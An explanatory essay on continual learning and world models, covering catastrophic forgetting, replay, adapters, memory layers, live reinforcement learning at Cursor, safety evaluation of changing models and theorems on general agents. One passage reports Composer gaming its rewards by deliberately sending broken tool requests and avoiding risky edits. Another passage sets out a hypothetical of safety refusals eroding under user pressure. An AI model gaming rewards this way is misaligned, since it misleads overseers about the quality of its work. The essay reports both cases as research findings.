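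Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that training on huge amounts of text encouraged people to imagine AGI as a finished system that can already do every job, because it made models better at nearly everything. By that standard, he said, "a human being is not an AGI", because each person lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning. He would rather build something like a superintelligent 15-year-old, an eager student who knows little but can become a programmer or a doctor. He agreed with the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that the aim is a mind that can learn to do every job.

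This is a good objection to any definition that no human could meet. Requiring a mind to be able to learn every job also makes learning necessary by definition. H.M., who kept his IQ but could hardly have trained for a new profession, would no longer qualify. A system that could do every existing job but learn nothing would fail to meet this requirement as soon as someone invented a new job.

But Sutskever's definition doesn't specify how the student learns. People learn by changing their brains, and since they are the only known examples of such learners, it is reasonable to expect a machine to need something similar. A frozen model with notes would meet the definition if it could become a competent doctor in the same time as a person and stay one. The case for changing the weights therefore depends on whether such a model could learn medicine this way, and no existing result shows that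 it could learn a whole profession.

Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, said in September 2026 that AGI was close, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. That forecast is compatible with either view of whether AGI requires continual learning, since a company may expect to solve continual learning soon or to manage without it. Legg's test for minimal AGI, which a forgetful system would fail, is also compatible with both views.

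### Learning forever without becoming general

A system can keep learning forever and still be unable to do most tasks. The program in Abel and colleagues' grid world never stops learning, but it can only move around a grid. It overwrites its table of estimates with each new version of the grid, so it has to relearn an old version when that version returns. It therefore meets their definition of a continual learner but not the ordinary one, which also requires preserving earlier knowledge. A better program could remember all ten versions and meet both definitions, but it could still only move around a grid.

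Patel seems to come much closer to saying that continual learning would be enough for AGI. He thinks that an AI able to learn on the job might quickly become a superintelligence in practice, without any further advance in algorithms, because copies doing every kind of work could merge what they learned in a way that a surgeon and a lawyer can't. However, the system he describes starts with a language model's broad knowledge and can learn any white-collar job as well as a person can, which already assumes a very general ability to learn. A spam filter that adjusts its weights after every message also learns continually, but pooling the lessons of a million copies would only make it better at filtering spam.

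## How models can be updated after deployment, and how well it works

A spam filter can adjust its weights after every message because it performs only one task. A language model uses the same weights for French, arithmetic, bookkeeping and thousands of other tasks, so a change that improves one can damage the others. Researchers call severe damage of this kind catastrophic forgetting, a term that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen introduced in 1989, according to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*. It is still the main technical obstacle to changing a model's weights while people use it.

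### How one training step damages an old skill

Suppose a tiny network scores each bill, and a high score means the bill is probably a duplicate. The network uses two features. Feature a is 1 if the amount matches an earlier bill, and feature b is 1 if the bill covers a new month. Each feature is 0 otherwise.

score = w₁a + w₂b

At first w₁ is 1 and w₂ is −1. The monthly rent matches an earlier amount and covers a new month, so it scores 0, which is correct. A duplicate bill matches an earlier amount but covers no new month, so it scores 1. The developer wants it to score 3, so the squared error is (3 − 1)² = 4.

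Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces this error. With a step size of 0.25, one step raises w₁ from 1 to 2 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because b is 0 for the duplicate. The duplicate now scores 2 and its error falls from 4 to 1, so the network has become better at spotting duplicates. But the rent's score also depends on w₁. That score rises from 0 to 1 and its error also rises from 0 to 1, which means the network now recognises the rent less well.

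The network could have scored both bills correctly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −3. The training step didn't find those weights because it used only the new bill.

A smaller step would have harmed the rent's score less, but it would also have taught the network less about duplicates. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to keep old ones, with a frozen model at the extreme of perfect stability and no plasticity.

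The same thing happens in real language models. Hou and colleagues describe experiments in which knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all got worse as training on new tasks continued. Among models with 1 to 7 billion weights, the larger ones forgot more. But some of the loss was recoverable, because the model still had the knowledge and had only stopped applying it to the old task.

### Replaying old data

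The simplest remedy is to mix old examples into the new training. If the developer follows the step on the duplicate with a step on the rent, the weights become 1.5 and −1.5. The rent scores 0 again and the duplicate scores 1.5, which is still better than its original score of 1. Repeating the two steps moves the weights towards 3 and −3.

For language models, developers usually combine replay with a change to the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. They raise the rate at the start of the new training, lower it gradually, and include a small share of the old text throughout. Hou and colleagues report that this method let models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learn from new collections of text with almost no loss of performance on the old ones. According to *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning*, the method can match retraining from scratch on all the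 data, and in tests on 114 snapshots of the web it needed a half to a third of the computation that retraining did.

Replay can change all of a model's weights, but it requires a separate training run and preserves only the knowledge and skills that the old examples cover. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues argue that a model has to rehearse more and more material as its experience grows (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025). Replay therefore suits a developer who updates one model every month better than a product that should learn from the office manager today. The product would also have to keep customers' conversations to replay what they taught it.

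### Adding a small set of weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. Suppose one part of a model is a table of weights, W, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner tables:

new weights = W + BA

If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 131,072 numbers, less than 1 per cent as many as W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. Transformer reports that an adapter takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, and that customers of Google's Vertex AI platform can train one for Gemini.

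While the adapter is in place, though, it affects the model's response to almost every input, so it can still damage old skills. A model that learns something every day would also need more and more adapters. The developer could merge each one into the main weights, but those weights would then lose their protection.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested repeated merging on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. They taught it twenty invented facts one at a time, training a new adapter for each fact and merging it into the model before starting the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. They tested whether the model could repeat a fact and also use it, for example by asking whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

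When the model was trained on each fact as the same sentence in two formats, it ended up answering only 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, it answered 46 per cent correctly. A separate experiment, which taught the model one fact and then ten more, showed that how well it retained the first depended on how the later ones were taught. Its accuracy on the original fact was about 8 per cent after training on repeated sentences and about 46 per cent after training on varied examples. The way it had learned the original fact had no clear effect.

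O'Neill and colleagues also examined 54 cases where the model had forgotten a fact and failed every question about it. They measured the log-probability the model assigned to a sentence stating the fact, and found that typically 69 per cent of the original increase remained. This fits the evidence that some forgetting is a failure to use knowledge that is still in the weights.

Even 46 per cent is a poor result for twenty facts. The unmodified model scored 91 per cent, under more lenient marking, when its prompt contained the relevant fact. For a short list of facts, a text file clearly works better than modifying the model.

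### Changing only a few memory slots

In the billing example, the developer could add a third weight that affects only bills from the supplier that sends duplicates. Raising it from 0 to 2 would give the duplicate the correct score of 3 without changing the rent's score. Lin and colleagues apply this idea to language models in a method called sparse memory finetuning.

They used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a table of a million memory slots replaced part of one layer. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses it, and a value, which affects the output. For each token, the model runs four parallel searches and retrieves the 32 slots with the best-matching keys in each. Training on new text could still do damage if it changed every slot the text used, because some of those slots also help with grammar and other general purposes. Lin and colleagues therefore give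 each slot a score:

score = (share of the new text's retrievals that use the slot) × log((N + 1)/(n + 1))

N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that used the slot. A slot that every batch used scores 0, however often the new text uses it, because log(1,001/1,001) is 0. A slot that accounts for 1 per cent of the new retrievals but was used in only nine of the ordinary batches scores about 0.046. When teaching the model single facts, the researchers changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step and froze the rest of the model.

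A model learned 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, with training changing only selected weights. Its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent with LoRA and 89 per cent when training could change all the weights. Neither of those methods learned more of the new facts. This is strong evidence that choosing which weights to change can prevent much of the forgetting. But the model was small and had a memory layer built in before its original training, and the tests covered facts rather than skills.

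Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2026) added memory layers to an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B. Replacing three of its layers damaged the model, so they first had to repair it by training the new parts on general conversations. Sparse updates then caused less forgetting than updating all the weights. However, the fully updated model also learned little of the new task in the time available, and the best way of choosing which memory slots to update varied with the material. For both reasons, these results support the method less strongly than Lin and colleagues' results do.

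### Models that produce their own updates

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training material. Given a passage, the model lists its implications, rewrites it in several ways, or turns it into questions and answers. Ordinary training then updates the weights on this material, and reinforcement learning rewards the model for writing material that improves its later answers. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples worked far better than repetition, which suggests why this could help. But better material doesn't by itself keep the model from forgetting what it learned before.

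*Autolearn* (2026) adds a filter in which the model looks for surprising content, checks it against what it already knows, and trains only on what passes, with larger updates where the evidence is stronger. This might keep out some false claims, but it could also keep out true ones, because a correction often contradicts what the model learned earlier, as the office manager's correction did.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to update a model without training. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its marked answers to mathematics problems. The model wrote code to change the weights, tested the result and decided whether to keep it. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Smaller models in the same family couldn't do this. The 2-billion-weight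 version made no edit, and the 9-billion-weight version reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

It is remarkable that a model can do this at all, but the experiment shows less about continual learning than the title suggests. The model's task was to reduce a particular kind of failure, such as answers that ran out of space. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times, so much of the gain may come from breaking such loops rather than from new mathematical knowledge. The first eight sessions that included a final check on reserved problems each started from the original weights, and five ended without an edit. These sessions were separate attempts that did not build on one another, and only the best was kept.

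### Weights that change while the model reads

All the methods so far need a separate session to change the model. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, instead attaches a small memory network that changes its own weights as text comes in, while the main model stays frozen. The memory network predicts one piece of information from another and takes a small training step based on its error. Larger errors cause larger changes, so a surprising fact changes the weights a lot and one the network already predicts correctly causes no change. Old contents gradually fade to make room for new ones.

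The largest Titans models in published experiments had 760 million weights. A Titans model fine-tuned for the task answered over 90 per cent of questions correctly when the relevant facts were scattered across a million tokens.

Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google extended the idea in Nested Learning, published in November 2025. Their model, Hope, has several layers of memory. Fast layers update after short stretches of text, and slower ones change less often, so they can preserve older material. In one test, models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in their context. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second. A version with three layers of memory did almost as well as if it had learned each language alone.

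Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Liu also said that people still have to prepare the material for these systems, whereas humans must work out from experience what there is to learn. Behrouz doubted that the work so far was enough to solve continual learning. Hope also had at most 1.3 billion weights, far fewer than commercial models.

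A model can change its weights during use without keeping the changes. NVIDIA's TTT-E2E, which S&P Global (2026) describes as a possible path to continual learning, trains the model to predict the next word of the text it is reading. A related method, In-place TTT, discards its changes before the next input. A model that uses it could update its weights on Monday when a user says their company's financial year doesn't start in January, and still assume on Tuesday that it does.

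### New domains and changing facts

Preserving old knowledge is useful only while it remains true. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a benchmark study from July 2026, tests for this by separating new subjects from changes to what the model already knows. It compares eight methods on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, though one of its tests also uses a larger model. The results for four of them show the main differences:

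- GEPA repeatedly rewrites the instructions in the model's prompt.
- ACE keeps a playbook of advice, also in the prompt.
- SDFT trains the weights on new examples while pulling the model's answers towards those of its previous version.
- GRPO samples several answers to each question and trains the weights to favour the better ones.

| What changes | Test | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
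| The subject | Using tools, then questions about finance, then biology | SDFT finished at or above its starting level in all three | GEPA improved by almost 40 per cent in finance and lost nearly all of it during biology |
| Particular facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia, November 2025 to February 2026 | GRPO improved on changed facts without a matching loss on the others | SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
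| A slow, noisy trend | Predicting share prices from company reports, 2015 to 2020 | SDFT reached about 62 per cent accuracy on future years | GRPO got worse, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a good one |
| The agent's own surroundings | Chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail | ACE raised the success of a larger model, with 32 billion weights, on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 per cent | Success fell as chains got longer |

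SDFT's results show why no single amount of stability suits every task. Keeping its previous answers helped the model when it moved from finance to biology, since learning biology doesn't make what it knew about finance wrong. When Wikipedia changed, the same tendency to keep old answers made it harder to replace outdated ones, and it also damaged the model's knowledge of facts that hadn't changed. GEPA scored highest on the changed facts, but it scored only 0.24 out of 1 by the last month, and its score on the unchanged facts also fell.

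The study concludes that prompt-based methods alone are insufficient in most of these settings. That is reasonable for Qwen3-8B, but this is a small model, with 8 billion weights, and it ran without step-by-step reasoning. A stronger model might use written advice much better. None of the eight methods looks up current facts in an outside store, which is how most products would handle a change to Wikipedia. In the Gmail test, the researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on successful work by a stronger agent. Its success rate on three-step chains rose from 0 to 40 per cent, which shows that it can learn from a teacher but not that it can learn from its own experience.

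Newer benchmarks are designed to measure how much learning itself contributes to performance. According to *Continual-ARC* (2026), one of these, CL-Bench, covers six real domains and scores a system by how much it outperforms a version that carries nothing forward from earlier tasks. This control is useful because a strong model can do well on a long series of tasks without learning anything from the earlier ones.

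### A deployed model that changes every few hours

The clearest commercial example of frequent weight updates is Composer, the programming model of the software company Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a system that can release an improved version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version of Composer, its coding model, and turns their reactions into rewards. For example, Composer gets a positive reward when a user keeps the code it wrote. Reinforcement learning then adjusts all the model's weights. The new version must pass tests before release to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. These tests partly protect against forgetting, because Cursor can keep the old version if the new one fails.

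In a comparison with real users, this process increased the share of Composer 1.5's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28 per cent and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 per cent. These gains are modest, but they were measured on users' own work rather than on a benchmark. Jackson and colleagues give no figures for forgetting. According to Cursor, later versions of Composer start from Kimi K2.5, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, so Cursor is applying its training methods to models far larger than Hope. However, the published gains from live updates are for the earlier Composer 1.5.

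Training a model on its own recent output may help to limit forgetting. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes research in which this kind of reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than training on examples from elsewhere, because it changed the model's behaviour less. O'Neill and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used one copy of a model to teach another. The learner retained 27 to 31 per cent accuracy on earlier facts when trained on its own answers, compared with 13 per cent when trained on the teacher's.

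Live training also gives the model new ways to cheat. Cursor was discarding examples that contained broken tool requests, so Composer learned to make one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff found both problems and changed the rewards. A system that keeps learning after deployment still depends on people to notice when it is learning the wrong thing.

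*A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* says that nobody yet ships "true online weight updates from user data at scale". Composer is nearly a counterexample. Each version stays fixed until the next release, but five hours is a short enough wait that this hardly matters for skills many programmers share. It matters more for one company's habits, because all users receive the same new version and training needs billions of tokens to produce a clear improvement, so a single team's correction has almost no effect. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

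### Separate weights, private data and poisoning

Giving every customer a separate model would solve that problem, but it would be expensive. At two bytes per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes, so a million copies would take up 54 petabytes. Providers also save money by processing many people's requests together on one set of weights, which is harder when each person has their own. Adapters need much less storage, but they bring back the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues measured.

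When users share one set of weights, what the model learns from one of them can affect the others. A model that learns from one company's invoices might reveal a supplier's name to a competitor, and a malicious user could try to teach the model something false or harmful that then affects everyone. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists privacy, poisoning, testing, record-keeping and undoing bad updates among the problems companies need to solve before they let deployed models change routinely. It expects companies to adopt revised notes and instructions first, because people can inspect and reverse them.

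Undoing an update is the hardest of these. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that a company can delete a harmful document from a database, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. The company can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but if it discovers the problem after three months, restoring that copy also erases everything useful the model learned in that time.

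### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

Safety evaluators normally test a fixed model and assume that the public will use the same one. The Oxford article describes a hypothetical programming assistant that refuses to write malicious software during evaluation but continues to learn from its users after release. Some users who object to its refusals are security professionals with good reasons for asking, so the assistant gradually learns to comply when users object. Six months later, it may help people it would have refused at release, even though nobody attacked it or decided to change its rules.

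The scenario is hypothetical, but there is evidence for the mechanism. Safety training changes the same weights as other training, so later training can erode it. Hou and colleagues cite TRACE, a benchmark in which training a model on a series of new tasks weakened both its safety behaviour and its general abilities.

Testing every new version would be difficult even for a company that releases all its updates centrally. An update every five hours would mean about 1,750 a year, and outside evaluators couldn't spend weeks on each. If every customer's copy learned separately, there would be far too many models to test. The Oxford article suggests limiting how far a model may move from its tested state before it must be retested, logging what it has learned, and keeping the parts that handle safety separate from the parts that learn. It also suggests that, after each update, developers check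 the internal mechanisms that produce refusals, though researchers don't yet have reliable tools for this.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how a system's behaviour changes over time, which they call its trajectory. They would describe the system at each point by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do). Before release, evaluators would run many copies through long series of realistic or hostile interactions, pausing the learning at intervals to test each copy and record how it had changed. Those records could be used to train a monitor that predicts how a system in use will change, so that the company could intervene before the system became dangerous.

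A model with frozen weights can also behave differently from the one that evaluators tested if it reads a growing file of notes. The Oxford article's sharp distinction between changing weights and keeping notes is therefore less useful for safety than for engineering, although notes are easier to inspect and delete than changes to weights.

Prediction may fail, as Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge. If a small difference between two copies doubled with every session, a difference of 0.001 would grow to more than 1 after ten sessions, and no realistic measurement at the start would reveal where each copy would end up. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, including a harmful one that it reaches only after an unusual series of conversations. Even a thousand harmless trials wouldn't rule out such a pattern, though a single example would prove it exists. Nobody knows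 how often real systems behave like this, since the proposal hasn't yet had a large practical test.

Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to choose learning methods that make behaviour easier to predict. An update rule could make small differences shrink instead of grow. A system could stop accumulating experience before its behaviour became too hard to forecast, or a monitor could pause the system's learning and restore an earlier state. Each of these precautions limits how far the system can adapt. A company that resets its assistant every month for safety also loses some of what the assistant learned about the job, and Patel considers the ability to learn on the job essential to AGI.

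## World models and whether general agents need them

Much of what people learn on the job is how to predict the results of different actions. An experienced clerk knows that if a payment is late, one supplier will phone and another will stop deliveries. Researchers call a system's knowledge of this kind a world model, and some think a system without one could never be an AGI, however much it remembered. Whether language models have world models depends partly on the definition. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers have used the term for models that predict how an environment changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together.

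### Answering, tracking and simulating

Chen and colleagues use "world model" in the least demanding sense. In a passage quoted at Daily Nous, they answer the objection that language models lack representations of their physical environment by saying that a system has a world model if it can predict how things would turn out under different circumstances. A system meets this standard if it can answer what-if questions, such as whether a glass that survived a fall onto a mattress would have survived a fall onto concrete.

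Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, instead say that a network has a world model if some internal state tracks the state of the world, and that it uses the model if its output depends on that internal state. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that converts its camera image into a position on a floor plan and steers by that position. They don't require the robot to predict what would happen if it turned left. They also don't think good predictions are enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a look-up table, but they think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game.

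Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, wants AI systems to plan with a learned simulator. The simulator predicts the next situation from the present one and a proposed action. A planner runs it repeatedly to predict the results of different series of actions, then chooses the best series.

A system can answer what-if questions well and still fail as a simulator. Suppose it gets 95 per cent of questions about a single step right, which most people would accept as evidence that it can predict what would happen if circumstances differed. If a plan has twenty steps and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting all twenty correctly is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. A planner that relied on the system would therefore have at least one prediction wrong nearly two times out of three. The system might also have no planner, in which case its correct answers would not affect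 what it did.

At Daily Nous, Ali Hasan objected that Chen and colleagues' definition conflicts with John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which they don't address. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He could answer what-if questions too, and Searle would deny that he understood them. This is a good objection if having a world model is supposed to prove understanding. It matters less if AGI is defined by performance. The more pressing question then is whether a system could perform well at long and varied tasks without a world model.

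### A theorem about capable agents

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot that keeps sensing and reacting doesn't need an internal one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a limit to this idea in *General agents contain world models*. Under certain assumptions, anyone who knows how a capable agent would act on enough different goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves.

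They assume an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent can see which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these probabilities never change. The agent always makes the same choice when given the same history and goal.

A simple goal is to reach some state, or take some action in it, now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or a set of alternative sequences where completing any one counts as success. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

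The theorem also requires a minimum level of competence, which Richens and colleagues call a regret bound. For every goal up to depth n,

P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ (delta) is the largest fraction by which the agent's success rate can fall short of the best possible agent's. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40 per cent of the time. Developers could have built or trained the agent in any way.

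Let p be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate of p whose error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A printer with two states, working and jammed, shows how the method works. The agent can press "print" or "reset". When the printer is working, "print" jams it with probability 0.3 and "reset" does nothing. When it is jammed, "reset" clears the jam and "print" does nothing. An observer who has never seen the printer wants to infer the probability of a jam from the agent's choices.

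The observer offers the agent two ways to succeed over the next ten print jobs. It can press "reset" first and succeed if the printer jams at most r times, or press "print" first and succeed if the printer jams more than r times. The opening press doesn't count as one of the ten jobs. Since the agent can't affect how often the printer jams, its opening press is in effect a bet on whether there will be more than r jams.

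| r | Chance of at most r jams | Chance of more than r jams | Better opening press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Print |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Print |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Reset |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | Reset |

A perfect agent presses "print" when r is 2 and "reset" when r is 3. From this switch, the observer can infer that the probability of a jam is between about 26 and 36 per cent. With a hundred jobs instead of ten, the switch comes between 29 and 30, which narrows the range to between 29.6 and 30.6 per cent.

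Longer goals give a better estimate because smaller errors in the agent's information lead to wrong bets. An agent that acted as if the probability were 33 per cent would make all the right bets over ten jobs, but over a hundred jobs it would bet wrongly when r was 30, 31 or 32. An agent therefore needs increasingly accurate information about the printer to keep doing well as goals get longer.

An imperfect agent makes the switch less exact. If δ is 0.2, the agent may choose the worse bet whenever its chance of success is at least 80 per cent of the better one's. Over a hundred jobs, the switch can then happen anywhere from r = 29 to r = 31, which still gives an estimate close to 30 per cent. The general formula gives a looser bound on the error because it has to cover the worst case. With p at 0.3 and δ at 0.2, the bound is 24 percentage points at depth 10, 7 points at depth 100 and 2.3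 points at depth 1,000.

Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method on an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed some goals completely, so the theorem did not apply to it. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agent learned to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work, though the evidence comes from only one small, artificial kind of environment.

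### What the theorem leaves open

The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. If the agent wants the printer to be jammed at the next step, it should press "print", and if it wants the printer to be working, it should press "reset". Those are the best choices whether "print" causes a jam 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent, so the probability can't be inferred from them. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so an agent could be perfect at one-step goals without a world model. A chatbot that answers one message at a time isn't necessarily limited to one-step goals, because a single answer can contain a long plan or proof whose steps depend on one another.

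The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see its whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment and agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below ½. An agent with δ at ½ could toss a coin for every bet, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also showed that for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternatives are enough, and the error then shrinks faster as goals get longer.

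The extension to hidden states is less useful than it sounds. Suppose the printer has no jam light. In Cifuentes's setting, the goal still concerns how often the printer really jams, so the agent can succeed without knowing that it has. If goals concerned only what the agent could observe, an agent that saw nothing would not need to know anything. The setting also has no deadline, so after the opening press the agent can press buttons at random and the required print jobs will eventually happen. Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might be false if the agent were penalised for taking too long. Most real jobs have deadlines, and people judge progress on them by what they can see.

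The theorem shows that an agent's choices, taken together, contain the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. A look-up table that listed a good action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem's conditions, so it would contain a world model in Richens and colleagues' sense, although Li and colleagues would presumably deny that it had one. The information could also be spread across a system. In a language model with a harness, some might be in the weights and some in files, such as the algebraic notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote about the games in ARC-AGI-3.

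An agent that moves to a new environment also needs to know what causes what. Suppose a warning light always comes on when the printer jams. The agent can plan perfectly in that office without knowing whether the jam turns on the light or a fault in the light's circuit causes the jam, until someone disconnects the light. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes of this kind must have learned a causal model.

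Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites their theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. Both claims are right if "world model" means information about how the environment behaves. But the theorem is poor evidence that developers must build a separate simulator, because it applies equally to an agent that acquired this information while learning to do its tasks.

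A system that could achieve long and varied goals under the theorem's assumptions would therefore have a world model in the informational sense, so nobody assessing it for AGI would need to check for one separately. Real workplaces don't meet those assumptions, since they change and are only partly visible. Richens and colleagues expect agents to need some learning during use wherever they can't learn an adequate model beforehand, which gives some support to the view that AGI requires continual learning.

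### Evidence from inside language models

The theorem doesn't show whether any existing language model is capable enough to need a world model. Good test scores alone can't settle this, because a network may have achieved them through a shortcut. In an example from *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, a network judged whether skin lesions were malignant partly by whether the picture contained a ruler. *Beyond World Models* (2025) describes the question as whether networks reproduce the causal processes behind their data or only manipulate surface patterns.

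One way to test whether a network represents a fact about the world is to train a probe, a simple function that predicts the fact from the numbers inside the network. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it. So researchers also change those numbers to represent a different situation and check whether the output changes to match.

The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and others described in 2022. They trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello to predict the next move, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Using probes, they recovered the contents of the board from the network's internal activations. When they altered this internal board, the network tended to predict moves that were legal on the altered board. This is good evidence of a world model in the tracking sense, though only of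 a game with 64 squares.

Probes can also mislead because, as Li and colleagues warn, the training data may already contain the structure that a probe finds. For example, counts of which words appear together roughly show which capitals belong to which countries, so a probe that recovers geography from a language model doesn't show that the network had to compute it. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as learned only if a function as simple as the probe couldn't recover it from the input.

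### Taxi routes and planets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested behaviour instead. They trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal, and one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between new pairs of points 97 per cent of the time.

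Predicting legal moves is a weak test, however. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect 4 with seven columns, each a thousand discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picked columns at random, without tracking the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore compared pairs of routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. A network with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after either route. On a scale where a perfect map scores 1, the network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and one trained on random walks scored 0.50. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others.

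This mattered when the networks had to handle detours. When the researchers replaced 1 per cent of the shortest-route network's turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and with 10 per cent replaced it fell to 8 per cent. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 74 per cent of the time when three-quarters of its turns were replaced.

Commercial models had similar problems. GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated different sets of clues as equivalent when they allowed the same seatings. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score can't be used to judge current ones. The result still shows that a system can solve a puzzle reliably without treating equivalent situations consistently.

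In a 2025 study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa and others trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and looked for a formula that fitted its predictions. The formula looked little like Newton's law of gravity, and it changed depending on which solar systems they sampled. The network could therefore predict orbits without having learned the simple law that produced them, much as astronomers could before Newton.

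### A good map that the network misuses

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the random-walk taxi network and reached a different conclusion from Vafa and colleagues. They could identify the taxi's position with at least 90 per cent accuracy at 99.6 per cent of intersections. They also found most of the connections between intersections, and a kind of compass representing the destination's direction.

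To test whether the network used this map, the researchers changed its internal representation of its position to a different intersection next to the destination. In 93 per cent of 200 test cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and it chose it in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers inserted the representation of a random intersection instead. This is strong evidence that the map guides the network's moves.

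The network makes mistakes because it stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. When a ride is long and the destination is still far away, which was rare in training, the signal for the correct intersection weakens and the network may act as if it were at a different one. Intersections with the same legal moves have similar patterns, so many of these mistakes still produce legal moves. The network can then recover its position from its recent route. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

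The map that Vafa and colleagues drew from the network's routes therefore misrepresented what the network contained. But their criticism still applies to the networks trained on shortest routes. In the smaller of these, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections, although it had a working compass. The network with the good map was trained on random walks, and it was worse at finding short routes than the network with the poor map. Researchers can be misled if they look only at a network's behaviour or only at its internal structure.

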